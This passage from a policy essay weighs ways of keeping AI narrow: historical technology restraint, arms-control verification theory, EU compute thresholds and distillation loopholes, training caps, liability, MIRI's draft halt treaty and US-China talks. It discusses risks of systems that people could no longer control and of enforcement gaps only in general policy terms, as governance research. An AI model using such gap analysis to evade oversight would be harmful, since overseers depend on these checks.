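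Printing comes closer. Muslims in the Ottoman Empire printed almost nothing in Arabic script until the 1720s, more than 250 years after Gutenberg, although Jews in Istanbul had been printing since the 1490s. Kathryn Schwartz argues in *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?* (2017) that there is little evidence for the sultans' ban that writers often blame. Readers may have been content with handwritten books. Whatever the reason, the Ottomans delayed printing but did not reject it for good.

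The Old Order Amish, a Christian community of roughly 400,000 people in North America, refuse to connect their homes to the electricity grid. They discuss how each new device would affect their community, much as Aguirre would like humanity to do with AI. But many of them use batteries or solar panels, and they buy goods made in factories that run on electricity. A modern state defends them, and they don't have to compete with other countries.

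No large state seems to have turned down electricity or computing. In the 1970s, Soviet leaders declined to fund OGAS, a national computer network for running the economy, largely because ministries fought over who would control it. The Soviet Union kept using computers for other purposes.

The absence of such cases is weaker evidence than it looks. The political scientists Vaynman and Volpe note in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) that governments have never agreed to limit enabling technologies such as electricity, but add that such limits would bring them little gain. Nobody thought electricity might wipe out humanity, so governments never had to weigh its benefits against that risk.

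Aguirre also asks for less than the comparison suggests. He would keep narrow systems and modest general ones, and rule out only those above a certain level of ability. The limits on uranium enrichment and encryption key length also restricted only the upper range of a technology. Iran kept to its enrichment limit while the 2015 agreement held, and inspectors could check its centrifuges. The limit on key length collapsed because millions of people had a daily use for stronger encryption and no inspector could stop them from copying the software.

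### What lists of examples leave out

Anyone who compiles cases of restraint will miss some, because people forget technologies that nobody built. Maas adds that historians may misread the cases they do find. If a state declined a promising weapon because of the risk, people may later assume the weapon could never have worked, and that the state would have raced to build it if it could have. Both mistakes make restraint look rarer than it was.

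The opposite mistake is to count a useless technology as an example of restraint, since abandoning it doesn't show that a military would give up a useful one. Radiological weapons probably belong in this category, as do some of the nuclear-powered aircraft and other costly military projects in Maas's survey.

A hypothetical example shows how much these errors can matter. Suppose people have considered 100 dangerous but valuable technologies, built 80 and held back from 20. If historians know about all 80 but only half of the 20, they will find restraint in 10 of 90 cases, or 11%, when the true figure is 20%. If they also mistake the abandonment of 15 useless projects for restraint, they will count 25 of 105, or 24%. The first error lowers the estimate and the second raises it, and nobody knows the size of either. Neither Grace nor Maas calculates a rate, and there is no complete list of technologies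 to calculate one from.

Another problem is that people have refrained from cloning humans for only about thirty years, while some people want a permanent ban on AGI. If Bostrom's conjecture is right, many examples of restraint may turn out to be delays. History better supports advocates who want only a few decades to make AI safe.

The lists disprove the claim that people always build what they can, but they don't show how likely restraint is in a new case. A better way to judge that is to look at what the successful cases of restraint had in common.

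### Telling military uses from civilian ones

Vaynman and Volpe apply this method to arms control. Almost every military technology has civilian uses, so an agreement must limit the weapon without crippling civilian industry. They argue that two features of a technology affect how hard this is.

Distinguishability is how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian uses. A battleship looks nothing like a cargo ship and takes a long time to convert, but a factory for armed drones may look just like a factory for delivery drones. When the two are hard to tell apart, states need intrusive inspections to catch cheating.

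Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. The more integrated it is, the more an inspector might learn about things other than the technology being inspected. An inspector in a busy shipyard may see much of the navy, while one in a uranium plant sees little that would help his country win a conventional war.

Countries in an arms control agreement need enough information to catch cheating, but they don't want to reveal so much that they become vulnerable. If a technology's military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, and it is widely used in both the armed forces and the civilian economy, any inspection thorough enough to catch cheating may reveal too much for countries to accept. Vaynman and Volpe call this the "dead zone".

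Their best evidence comes from technologies that changed over time. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze, largely because the Soviet space programme used the same rockets and launch sites as its missiles. The Americans wanted inspections, which the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles stood in underground silos, while larger space rockets flew from well-known sites. The Americans could now tell the two apart from a distance, so they dropped the demand for inspections and the two countries agreed on limits.

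Satellites, by contrast, became harder to restrict. Early ones had obvious purposes, and in 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to put nuclear weapons in orbit. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. Armies and businesses both relied on satellites by then. The Soviets wanted a ban on anti-satellite weapons to include the American space shuttle. The Americans insisted that the shuttle was a civilian craft but could not find an acceptable way to prove it. Three rounds of talks failed between 1978 and 1989.

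Vaynman and Volpe then classified 24 military technologies, some of which changed enough to count more than once, for a total of 29 cases. Counting the cases in which states reached some kind of agreement gives this result:

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | 2 of 2 | 16 of 16 |
| Hard to distinguish | 3 of 6 | 1 of 5 |

The count is strong evidence that distinguishability matters. States reached an agreement in all 18 cases where outsiders could tell military from civilian uses, although victors imposed three of those agreements on defeated countries. States reached one in only four of the other 11 cases.

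The evidence for integration is much weaker. The difference between three of six and one of five could easily be due to chance, and one of the classifications is debatable. Vaynman and Volpe rate both chemical technology and modern biotechnology as hard to distinguish and as common in industry but not in armed forces. Yet they put chemistry among the technologies with few uses and biotechnology in the dead zone. If chemistry were grouped with biotechnology, states would have reached agreement at nearly the same rate in both groups, in two of five cases with few uses and two of six with many.

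Chemical weapons control matters for AI because it is a success. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, inspectors visit ordinary commercial factories. Companies worried about their trade secrets and won limits on what inspectors could see, but the inspections went ahead. Countries can therefore sometimes inspect a technology even when it is spread throughout industry and its military uses are hard to distinguish from its civilian ones.

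Applied to the technologies that people most often compare with AI, the theory gives the following picture.

| Technology | Can outsiders tell military from civilian uses? | How widely is it used? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | No, the same plants can make fuel and bomb material | Few uses, mostly isolated from other activities | A treaty with intrusive inspections |
| Biology since 1953 | No | Widely in industry, little in armed forces | A ban without inspections |
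| AI | Probably not, since the difference may lie in the code | Increasingly widely in both | Vaynman and Volpe expect controls on military AI to fail |

Their prediction about AI concerns agreements that limit military systems but not civilian ones. Aguirre's proposal would bind everyone, so inspectors would have to tell permitted systems from forbidden ones, but not military from civilian. That may be easier if the rule depends on the number of chips and harder if it depends on what the model can do. Inspections could still reveal secrets, because one data centre may serve banks, hospitals and an intelligence agency.

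Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states instead limit harmful actions, such as certain kinds of attack, because other countries can see the effects without inspecting the technology. They admit that those countries could then respond only after the damage is done. That may be tolerable for a cyberattack, but it would not help against a system that people could no longer control.

### What researchers take from the comparisons

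Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history to recommend policies for AI. The works cover the early years of the bomb, strategy between rival states, international institutions and domestic safety rules. Critics of the comparison usually object that AI is software, that private companies lead its development, that it changes quickly and that people disagree about its dangers. Hatz accepts these differences but argues that they don't make the comparison worthless.

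She finds that researchers often use nuclear history for purposes that don't require AI to be like a bomb. Some borrow concepts, as in a proposal to adapt mutually assured destruction so that each state deters its rivals from seeking superintelligence by threatening to sabotage the attempt. Others look for mistakes to avoid, such as the Baruch Plan's apparent attempt to preserve an American lead. The early plans for international control are also a reminder that serious officials once considered very ambitious ideas.

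This is a reasonable defence of studying nuclear history, but it doesn't help much in deciding whether restraint on AI would succeed, because a concept can clarify a problem without making it easier to solve. Hatz included only works that set out to draw lessons from the nuclear case, so it isn't surprising that they found some.

The most useful disagreement among these works is about inspection. Many express doubt that an agency like the IAEA could monitor software. One study argues that if inspectors concentrated on chips, their task could be only about as hard as nuclear inspection. Another also favours controlling chips but warns that they are harder to detect than radioactive material, and that a trained model, which anyone with the weights can copy, has no nuclear equivalent.

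Vermeer's comparison of nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering helps explain that disagreement. Of the four, only nuclear technology combined danger, military and civilian uses, high development costs and dependence on physical materials that governments could control. Encryption was cheap to develop and did not depend on such materials. Vermeer concludes that nuclear-style rules might suit AI if dangerous systems continue to need scarce equipment, but that aggressive controls could backfire if people can build such systems on ordinary computers.

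Training a leading model currently takes large, expensive facilities, as enriching uranium does. Once somebody publishes the weights, though, the model spreads like encryption software. A restriction is therefore most likely to work before training, and it becomes less likely to work as better chips and methods make the same model cheaper to train.

Vermeer also thought in 2024 that restraint would need much wider agreement about the danger, perhaps after an incident that alarmed the public. The attack on Hugging Face in 2026 had some of that effect on the companies, whose leaders then endorsed a slower pace. It did not persuade President Trump, and it was far less shocking than Hiroshima.

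### What AI lacks

Maas himself warns that AI lacks several features that seem to have helped people hold back from other technologies. One is a long and uncertain path to the finished product with nothing to sell along the way. A half-finished nuclear bomb is worthless, so a government that loses interest can cancel the project and save money. By contrast, each step towards AGI has produced a model that customers pay for, and the revenue helps fund the next step.

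A technology is also easier to end when it has a single owner. The US Army ran the American biological weapons programme, so Nixon could end it with an announcement. No president or chief executive could end AI development that way, because several companies in at least two rival countries are building similar systems. Chip production is more concentrated, which gives governments some of the control they lack over developers.

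Maas also listed public aversion, which he thought was absent or weaker for AI in 2022. That has partly changed. In the 2025 poll, most American respondents opposed building superintelligence before scientists agree that it is safe. But revulsion helped stop human cloning partly because nobody relied on clones, whereas a large part of the world now uses general-purpose AI. Politicians could more easily ban a future system than one that voters already use at work.

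The profitable products developed on the way to AGI also make restraint easier in one respect. A country that stopped short of AGI could keep using the models it already had, whereas countries that gave up the bomb had no partial version to use. But the companies selling those models would have the money, staff and equipment to build the forbidden ones, much as a plant that makes reactor fuel has most of what it needs for a bomb.

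## Laws and agreements that would keep AI narrow

Nobody can measure an AI system's generality the way an inspector can measure how much uranium-235 a sample contains, so governments can't limit it with a number, as they can with enrichment. People who want the law to permit narrow AI but limit general AI have to measure something else, and most have chosen training compute.

### How European law defines a general-purpose model

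The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024. It defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". The definition also requires that other developers can build the model into a variety of products. It applies however the company sells the model, but exempts models used only for research before release. A company may struggle to tell whether its own model meets the definition, because the Act does not say how many tasks make a wide range.

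The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as general-purpose if its developer used more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP to train it and it can generate text, speech, or images or video from a written request. Language matters most in this test because the Commission thinks no other kind of output gives a model such a wide range of abilities. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP poses "systemic risk", and its provider must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

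For many language models, the Commission accepts a simple estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are mostly the network's weights. When the model processes a token, it does about one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much calculation, or four more operations, which brings the total to about six operations per parameter for each token.

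A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens would be about the size of Meta's Llama 3 70B from 2024. Its training compute would be 6 × (7 × 10<sup>10</sup>) × (1.5 × 10<sup>13</sup>), or 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

Aguirre's proposed cap on training and a draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would both restrict general AI using the same measure. The treaty appears in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). MIRI was called the Singularity Institute when Karnofsky criticised it in 2012.

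| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | The example model |
|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose | 10<sup>23</sup> | 63 times the threshold, so covered |
| EU, systemic risk | 10<sup>25</sup> | 63% of the threshold, so not covered |
| MIRI's draft treaty, ban | 10<sup>24</sup> | 6.3 times the threshold, so banned |
| Aguirre's cap, ban | 10<sup>27</sup> | Less than 1% of the threshold, so allowed |

The same model would therefore face fairly light duties in Europe, be illegal to train under the treaty and fall far below Aguirre's limit.

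### Two ways a compute threshold goes wrong

A threshold can include a large model that is narrow. One of the Commission's examples is a model trained with 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP that only turns speech into text. It meets the test because it generates text and its training compute is ten times the threshold, but the Commission exempts it because transcription is a narrow set of tasks. A weather or chess model of the same size doesn't meet the test, since it produces no language.

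Europe avoids this mistake by letting officials overrule the compute threshold. A rule based on compute alone doesn't allow such exceptions. Evo 2, a DNA model from the Arc Institute, has 40 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. That comes to about 2.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, more than twice the level at which the draft treaty bans training, although the model works only with genomes. Its ability to help design viruses is a good reason to monitor it, even though it is not a general-purpose model.

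A threshold can also miss a small general-purpose model. Suppose a developer uses the 70-billion-parameter model to write a trillion tokens of worked answers, then trains an 8-billion-parameter model on them, a method called distillation. Training the smaller model takes 4.8 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, about half the European threshold. The developer doesn't have to count the computation that trained the larger one.

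When the Commission assesses systemic risk, it counts the compute used to generate private training text. At two operations per parameter per token, that adds 1.4 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, bringing the total to about 1.9 × 10<sup>23</sup>, or 2% of the systemic-risk threshold. The student model could therefore acquire much of the teacher's general ability without triggering either presumption.

Something close to this has already happened. When the Commission set the lower threshold, it examined eight widely used models with roughly a billion parameters. One of them, a language model with 3.8 billion parameters, took 7.5 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP to train, which is below the threshold. Another has 600 million parameters but is above the threshold because its developer trained it on far more text. The first model's figures match those of Phi-3-mini, which Microsoft trained partly on text generated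 by other models.

Officials can correct this mistake too. The Commission can treat a model below the threshold as general-purpose if it is unusually versatile, and according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it can designate a model as a systemic risk whatever its training compute. But someone has to notice the model first, and a small training run attracts no attention, whereas a company can hardly hide tens of thousands of chips from its suppliers and power company.

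### Testing abilities or uses instead

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but concede that nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities before training it. Testing the model after training is too late to prevent its creation.

*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) describes another difficulty. To test a system built for one task, evaluators hold back some examples with known answers and count how many it gets right. A general model has no single task, so they test broad abilities such as reasoning, often with questions that don't resemble the work people give the model. A regulator can therefore show that a model is general by finding many things it does well, but would have to try an enormous number of tasks to show that it is narrow.

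Wang and colleagues recommend that governments regulate uses and their effects. The same model can write children's stories, draft contracts and screen job applicants. Each use raises different concerns, and the amount of compute used to train the model is a poor guide to any of them. This argument is persuasive for discrimination in hiring or errors in legal documents.

Rules about how AI is used would not keep it narrow. A general model sold only to radiologists keeps its other abilities, so restricting its sale would not protect anyone if people lost control of it. Such rules suit people who accept general models but object to some of the jobs they do, while preventing anyone from building the models would require a rule on training.

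Europe combines the approaches for its most capable models. A company that expects to use more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train a model must tell the Commission within two weeks, and it may argue that the model lacks the abilities that make such models risky. Officials use the compute threshold to identify which models to examine, then decide what to do based on a judgement about each model. Any law meant to keep AI narrow would probably need both steps, because a threshold alone would misclassify too many models, and officials who relied only on judging models would act too late.

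### Caps on training and running AI

Aguirre would cap the total computation for training a model at 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP and the speed at which a system runs at 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP per second. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, performs about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second, so the speed cap equals the combined full speed of roughly 100,000 H100s. He wants the speed cap because an AI system that thinks much faster than people is hard to supervise, even if training it took little computation. Developers could build both general and narrow systems below the caps, subject to other rules.

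Developers would keep standard accounts of the computation they use, and outsiders would certify those accounts. Chips could also enforce the limits through security features like those in modern phones. Governments could require the few companies that make advanced AI chips to include these features. But the chips already in use lack them, and Scher and colleagues expect owners could get around today's versions. Inspectors would therefore have to visit data centres for some years.

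The caps work only if dangerous abilities require a great deal of computation. The main objection is that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls each year, by a factor of three according to an estimate cited by Scher and colleagues. At that rate, a level of ability that takes 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP to reach today would be possible under a cap of 10<sup>27</sup> in about two years.

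Governments could respond by lowering the cap on a schedule. Europe's law already allows the Commission to adjust its threshold. That works for a while, but each reduction brings more companies and universities under the rule, and eventually ordinary computers. The cap may also have been too high from the start. If OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra with less than 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, Aguirre's cap would have allowed a model that is plausibly strong in all three properties he wants to keep apart.

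### Strict liability

Aguirre's second measure would impose strict liability on developers of systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Normally, someone who sues over an accident has to show that the other side was careless or that a product was defective. Under strict liability, the person responsible pays however careful they were, as the owner of a tiger does in many countries. Systems that lack one of the three properties could qualify for a "safe harbour", with ordinary liability.

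A company could still build AGI under this approach if it were willing to pay for the harm, and no inspector would have to approve the project. Courts would decide after an accident whether the system had all three properties, though insurers would probably ask before agreeing to cover it.

The premise is that companies build dangerous systems because other people bear most of the risk. Suppose a company expects a system to earn $10 billion and to have a 1% chance of doing $2 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $20 billion, so a company that had to pay for all the damage would not build it. But a company worth $500 billion can't pay more than that. Its expected loss is 1% of $500 billion, or $5 billion, so the system still looks profitable.

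Liability is therefore weakest against the disasters that worry Aguirre most, and after an extinction nobody would be left to sue. Lawmakers could require developers to buy insurance, but no insurer could cover $2 trillion either. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has proposed that courts award extra damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophes. Companies would then pay for some of the risk while they still can, but only if smaller accidents happen first. Strict liability is a good way to steer companies toward safer products, but it doesn't adequately replace a cap.

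The safe harbour would also raise the question of who made the system dangerous. If a company sells a passive question-answering model and a customer adds a short program that turns it into an agent, the customer has created the third property. A law that held only the customer liable would give the company little reason to make the conversion difficult.

### A treaty that halts general AI and exempts narrow systems

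MIRI's draft goes much further than Aguirre's proposals. It would ban any training run above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either side could refuse. Smaller runs would need no permission. People could keep using existing models, including the 50 to 100 that already exceeded the limit in mid-2025, but developers could not use more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP to train one of them further.

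The draft would let a technical body exempt activities such as self-driving cars and medical technology, even from the ban on the largest training runs, unless the United States or China vetoed the exemption. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, materials and climate modelling, would also remain legal as long as it did not advance general abilities. Evo 2 or a very large weather model could therefore get permission.

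The best medical and coding tools are harder to accommodate, because developers usually make them from general models. The allowance for further training helps, since 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP is enough to train the 70-billion-parameter example on about 240 billion more tokens, far more than most specialisation needs. Developers could keep making specialised tools for years, but the general models they started from would no longer improve.

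The plan would verify compliance by monitoring chips. Within 120 days, each country would move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost around $500,000 in 2025, into declared buildings. A cluster of exactly 16 would need two years at full speed to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, so a small hidden cluster would be of little use. At the declared sites, inspectors would use cameras, measure electricity use and rerun some of the work to check whether the operator had described it honestly. They could also limit the speed of the connections between chips. Training on many chips needs much faster connections than running a finished model, so this limit would prevent such training while still allowing finished models to run.

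Counting chips is not enough if training methods keep improving. At the threefold yearly rate, the computation needed to train a model as capable as the 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP example would fall below the ban's threshold within 20 months. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research on better ways to train general models and on better AI chips. They admit that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", but estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research. Governments would use interviews, whistleblowers and spying to detect violations.

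The plan assumes that superintelligence could come soon and might well kill everyone. The team considers even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable. Someone who thinks the risk is much lower, or expects governments to have decades of warning, has little reason to accept such a burdensome agreement.

A serious objection is that a system for tracking chips and researchers could help authoritarian governments. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because whoever first controlled a superintelligence could have more power than any government has today. That is a reasonable answer if superintelligence is close. If it is far away, people would live under surveillance for a long time to be protected from something nobody could yet build.

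The draft also mostly leaves people free to run existing models, because in August 2025 those models did not seem able to advance AI research much on their own. According to the draft, if AI could substantially automate AI development, governments would also have to control how people run it, which is harder and more intrusive. By August 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude was leading about a quarter of the company's research and development. A treaty signed now would probably need those controls, so the 2025 draft is already too weak for its purpose.

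### Mutual restraint without a treaty

Without signing an agreement, the United States and China could also each announce a limit on AI, keep to it and watch whether the other did the same. Aguirre prefers to start this way. The limit could allow narrow systems and today's general models, and neither country would have to admit foreign inspectors.

Without inspectors, each would depend on satellites, spies and records of chip sales. How well that works depends heavily on the limit. The table shows how many H100 chips and how much power it takes to finish a training run in 30 days, assuming the chips work at half their full speed and each uses 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling.

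| Training run (FLOP) | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>24</sup> | 780 | 1.1 megawatts |
| 10<sup>25</sup> | 7,800 | 11 megawatts |
| 10<sup>27</sup> | 780,000 | 1.1 gigawatts |

A site that draws a gigawatt uses about as much electricity as a large nuclear reactor produces, so a rival would have a good chance of finding it. A site that draws a megawatt could be in an ordinary warehouse, so countries could check Aguirre's cap from outside much more easily than MIRI's. Even under Aguirre's higher cap, a cheater could use a smaller site by training more slowly, because a run that lasts a year needs only about 65,000 chips and 90 megawatts, and newer chips need less.

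Monitoring would also have to last as long as the promise. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) study a different promise, in which the United States builds powerful AI but commits not to use it to threaten other countries' survival. They argue that rivals might not believe this promise because a penalty that seems large now could be trivial to a country that AI had made far richer and stronger, and because a later government might have other aims.

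A promise not to build the system largely avoids the first problem, since neither country gains the overwhelming power that would make penalties meaningless. The second problem remains, because the chips and engineers would still be there and a new president could restart the work.

The usual objection to an agreement to keep AI narrow is that China or America would cheat. Tegmark replies that nobody wins a suicide race, but this persuades only a government that already accepts the danger. It is disputed whether both governments think the danger is high enough to make winning worthless.

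### Licensing

A licensing law would forbid companies from training or releasing certain models without government permission. Aguirre would set the requirements by tier, with the strictest for systems strong in all three properties. Tegmark's safety standards would work much the same way.

Whether licensing keeps AI narrow depends on the standard developers must meet. If regulators demand a guarantee of control that nobody can yet give, licensing amounts to a ban on general AI until somebody can. If they accept test results and a safety plan, general AI becomes an ordinary regulated product. Campaigners and companies can therefore both support licensing while expecting opposite results.

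Under licensing, an agency would check applications, test models and visit the companies. Nuclear power already has this kind of close supervision, with two resident inspectors from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission at each commercial plant. But those inspectors know what a safe reactor looks like. Licensing AI depends on regulators being able to recognise a safe general model, which is doubtful given the trouble with capability tests.

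Critics also object that licensing protects the largest companies, which can afford lawyers and paperwork. A high threshold is a good answer to this, because if the law covers only models that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, an application adds little to the cost and a start-up making a narrow medical tool never has to apply. But a high threshold misses distilled models, and Kapoor and Narayanan expect any barrier of this kind to fail once training becomes cheap.

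### Paying for narrow tools

Governments could instead make narrow AI more attractive. They could pay for data and research in chosen fields, offer prizes, or have hospitals and weather services buy specialised systems. These measures would not ban anything, and compliance would be simple to check because buyers could test whether the tools work.

The obvious weakness is that no science budget can compete with the hundreds of billions of dollars a year that companies invest in AI, most of it now in general models. Some companies would also take the public money and keep building general AI.

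However, public funding does not have to match private funding if it pays for what companies neglect. The two fields where specialized systems most clearly lead, weather and protein structure, both relied on data that governments had paid for over decades. AlphaFold learned from structures in a public archive that researchers had been adding to since 1971, and weather models learn from Europe's ERA5 records. Similar datasets for battery materials or soil might help narrow tools succeed in those fields too, and would be useful even to people who see no danger in general AI.

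Funding narrow AI depends on narrow systems being able to do the jobs people want done. A health service that refused to buy anything derived from a general model would have excellent tools for reading some scans but would have to reject most of the assistants that answer doctors' questions. Funding is therefore a good way to find out how far narrow AI can go, but it cannot stop anyone from building general models.

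### What governments have adopted

No government had adopted a policy of avoiding general-purpose AI by early December 2026. Governments that regulate it mostly require companies to document, test or report on their models, and the governments of the leading countries want more general AI.

The European Union has the most developed law, the AI Act. Its duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on sale when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission says general-purpose models play "a significant role in AI innovation", and it lightened the rules for companies that adapt them. Such a company takes on a provider's duties only if its adaptation uses more than a third of the original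 model's training compute, or 2.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP for the 70-billion-parameter example.

The US federal government has relied mainly on voluntary measures. A centre in the Commerce Department tests models under agreements with their developers, and the safety accord that Trump signed with six companies in September is also voluntary. Members of Congress have proposed stronger rules. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would require developers that use more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing before release, and would fine those that don't at least $1 million a day. The requirement is close to licensing, but the bill would not stop a company from training a general model.

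A California law with the same threshold took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but it does not require them to get permission to build anything.

The federal government has been more willing to restrict chips. Since 2022 it has limited which AI chips companies may sell to China, though it has changed the rules several times. These controls could help enforce a cap, because they require officials to track where chips go. They are currently meant to keep America ahead, and they do not limit how many chips an American company can use.

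China requires companies to register many public chatbots and assess their security, with particular attention to political content. It also has a national plan, AI Plus, to spread AI through industry, science and public services. Neither policy favours narrow systems over general ones.

The United States and China agreed during Trump's visit to China in May 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Semafor reported that the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wanted to discuss how to keep powerful models away from "nonstate actors" such as terrorists. That aim requires the two governments to cooperate, but it doesn't require either to restrain its own AI development.

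In September the United States and China went a little further, agreeing to hold talks that would begin by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) described a channel for handling AI-related incidents. Bessent expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command" (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). At the September meeting, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. The dialogue does not commit either country to slowing AI development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026).

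MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, support the talks but want them limited to exchanging technical advice on shared dangers such as cyberattacks. They would exclude export controls and oppose anything like an arms control negotiation. They reasonably argue that a narrow agenda is more likely to survive the two countries' other disputes. Scher and colleagues would also begin with transparency and confidence-building, but as the first stage of a halt. The new channel would need to change a good deal to serve that purpose, because it lets each government warn the other about an accident but does not oblige either to disclose its planned training runs.
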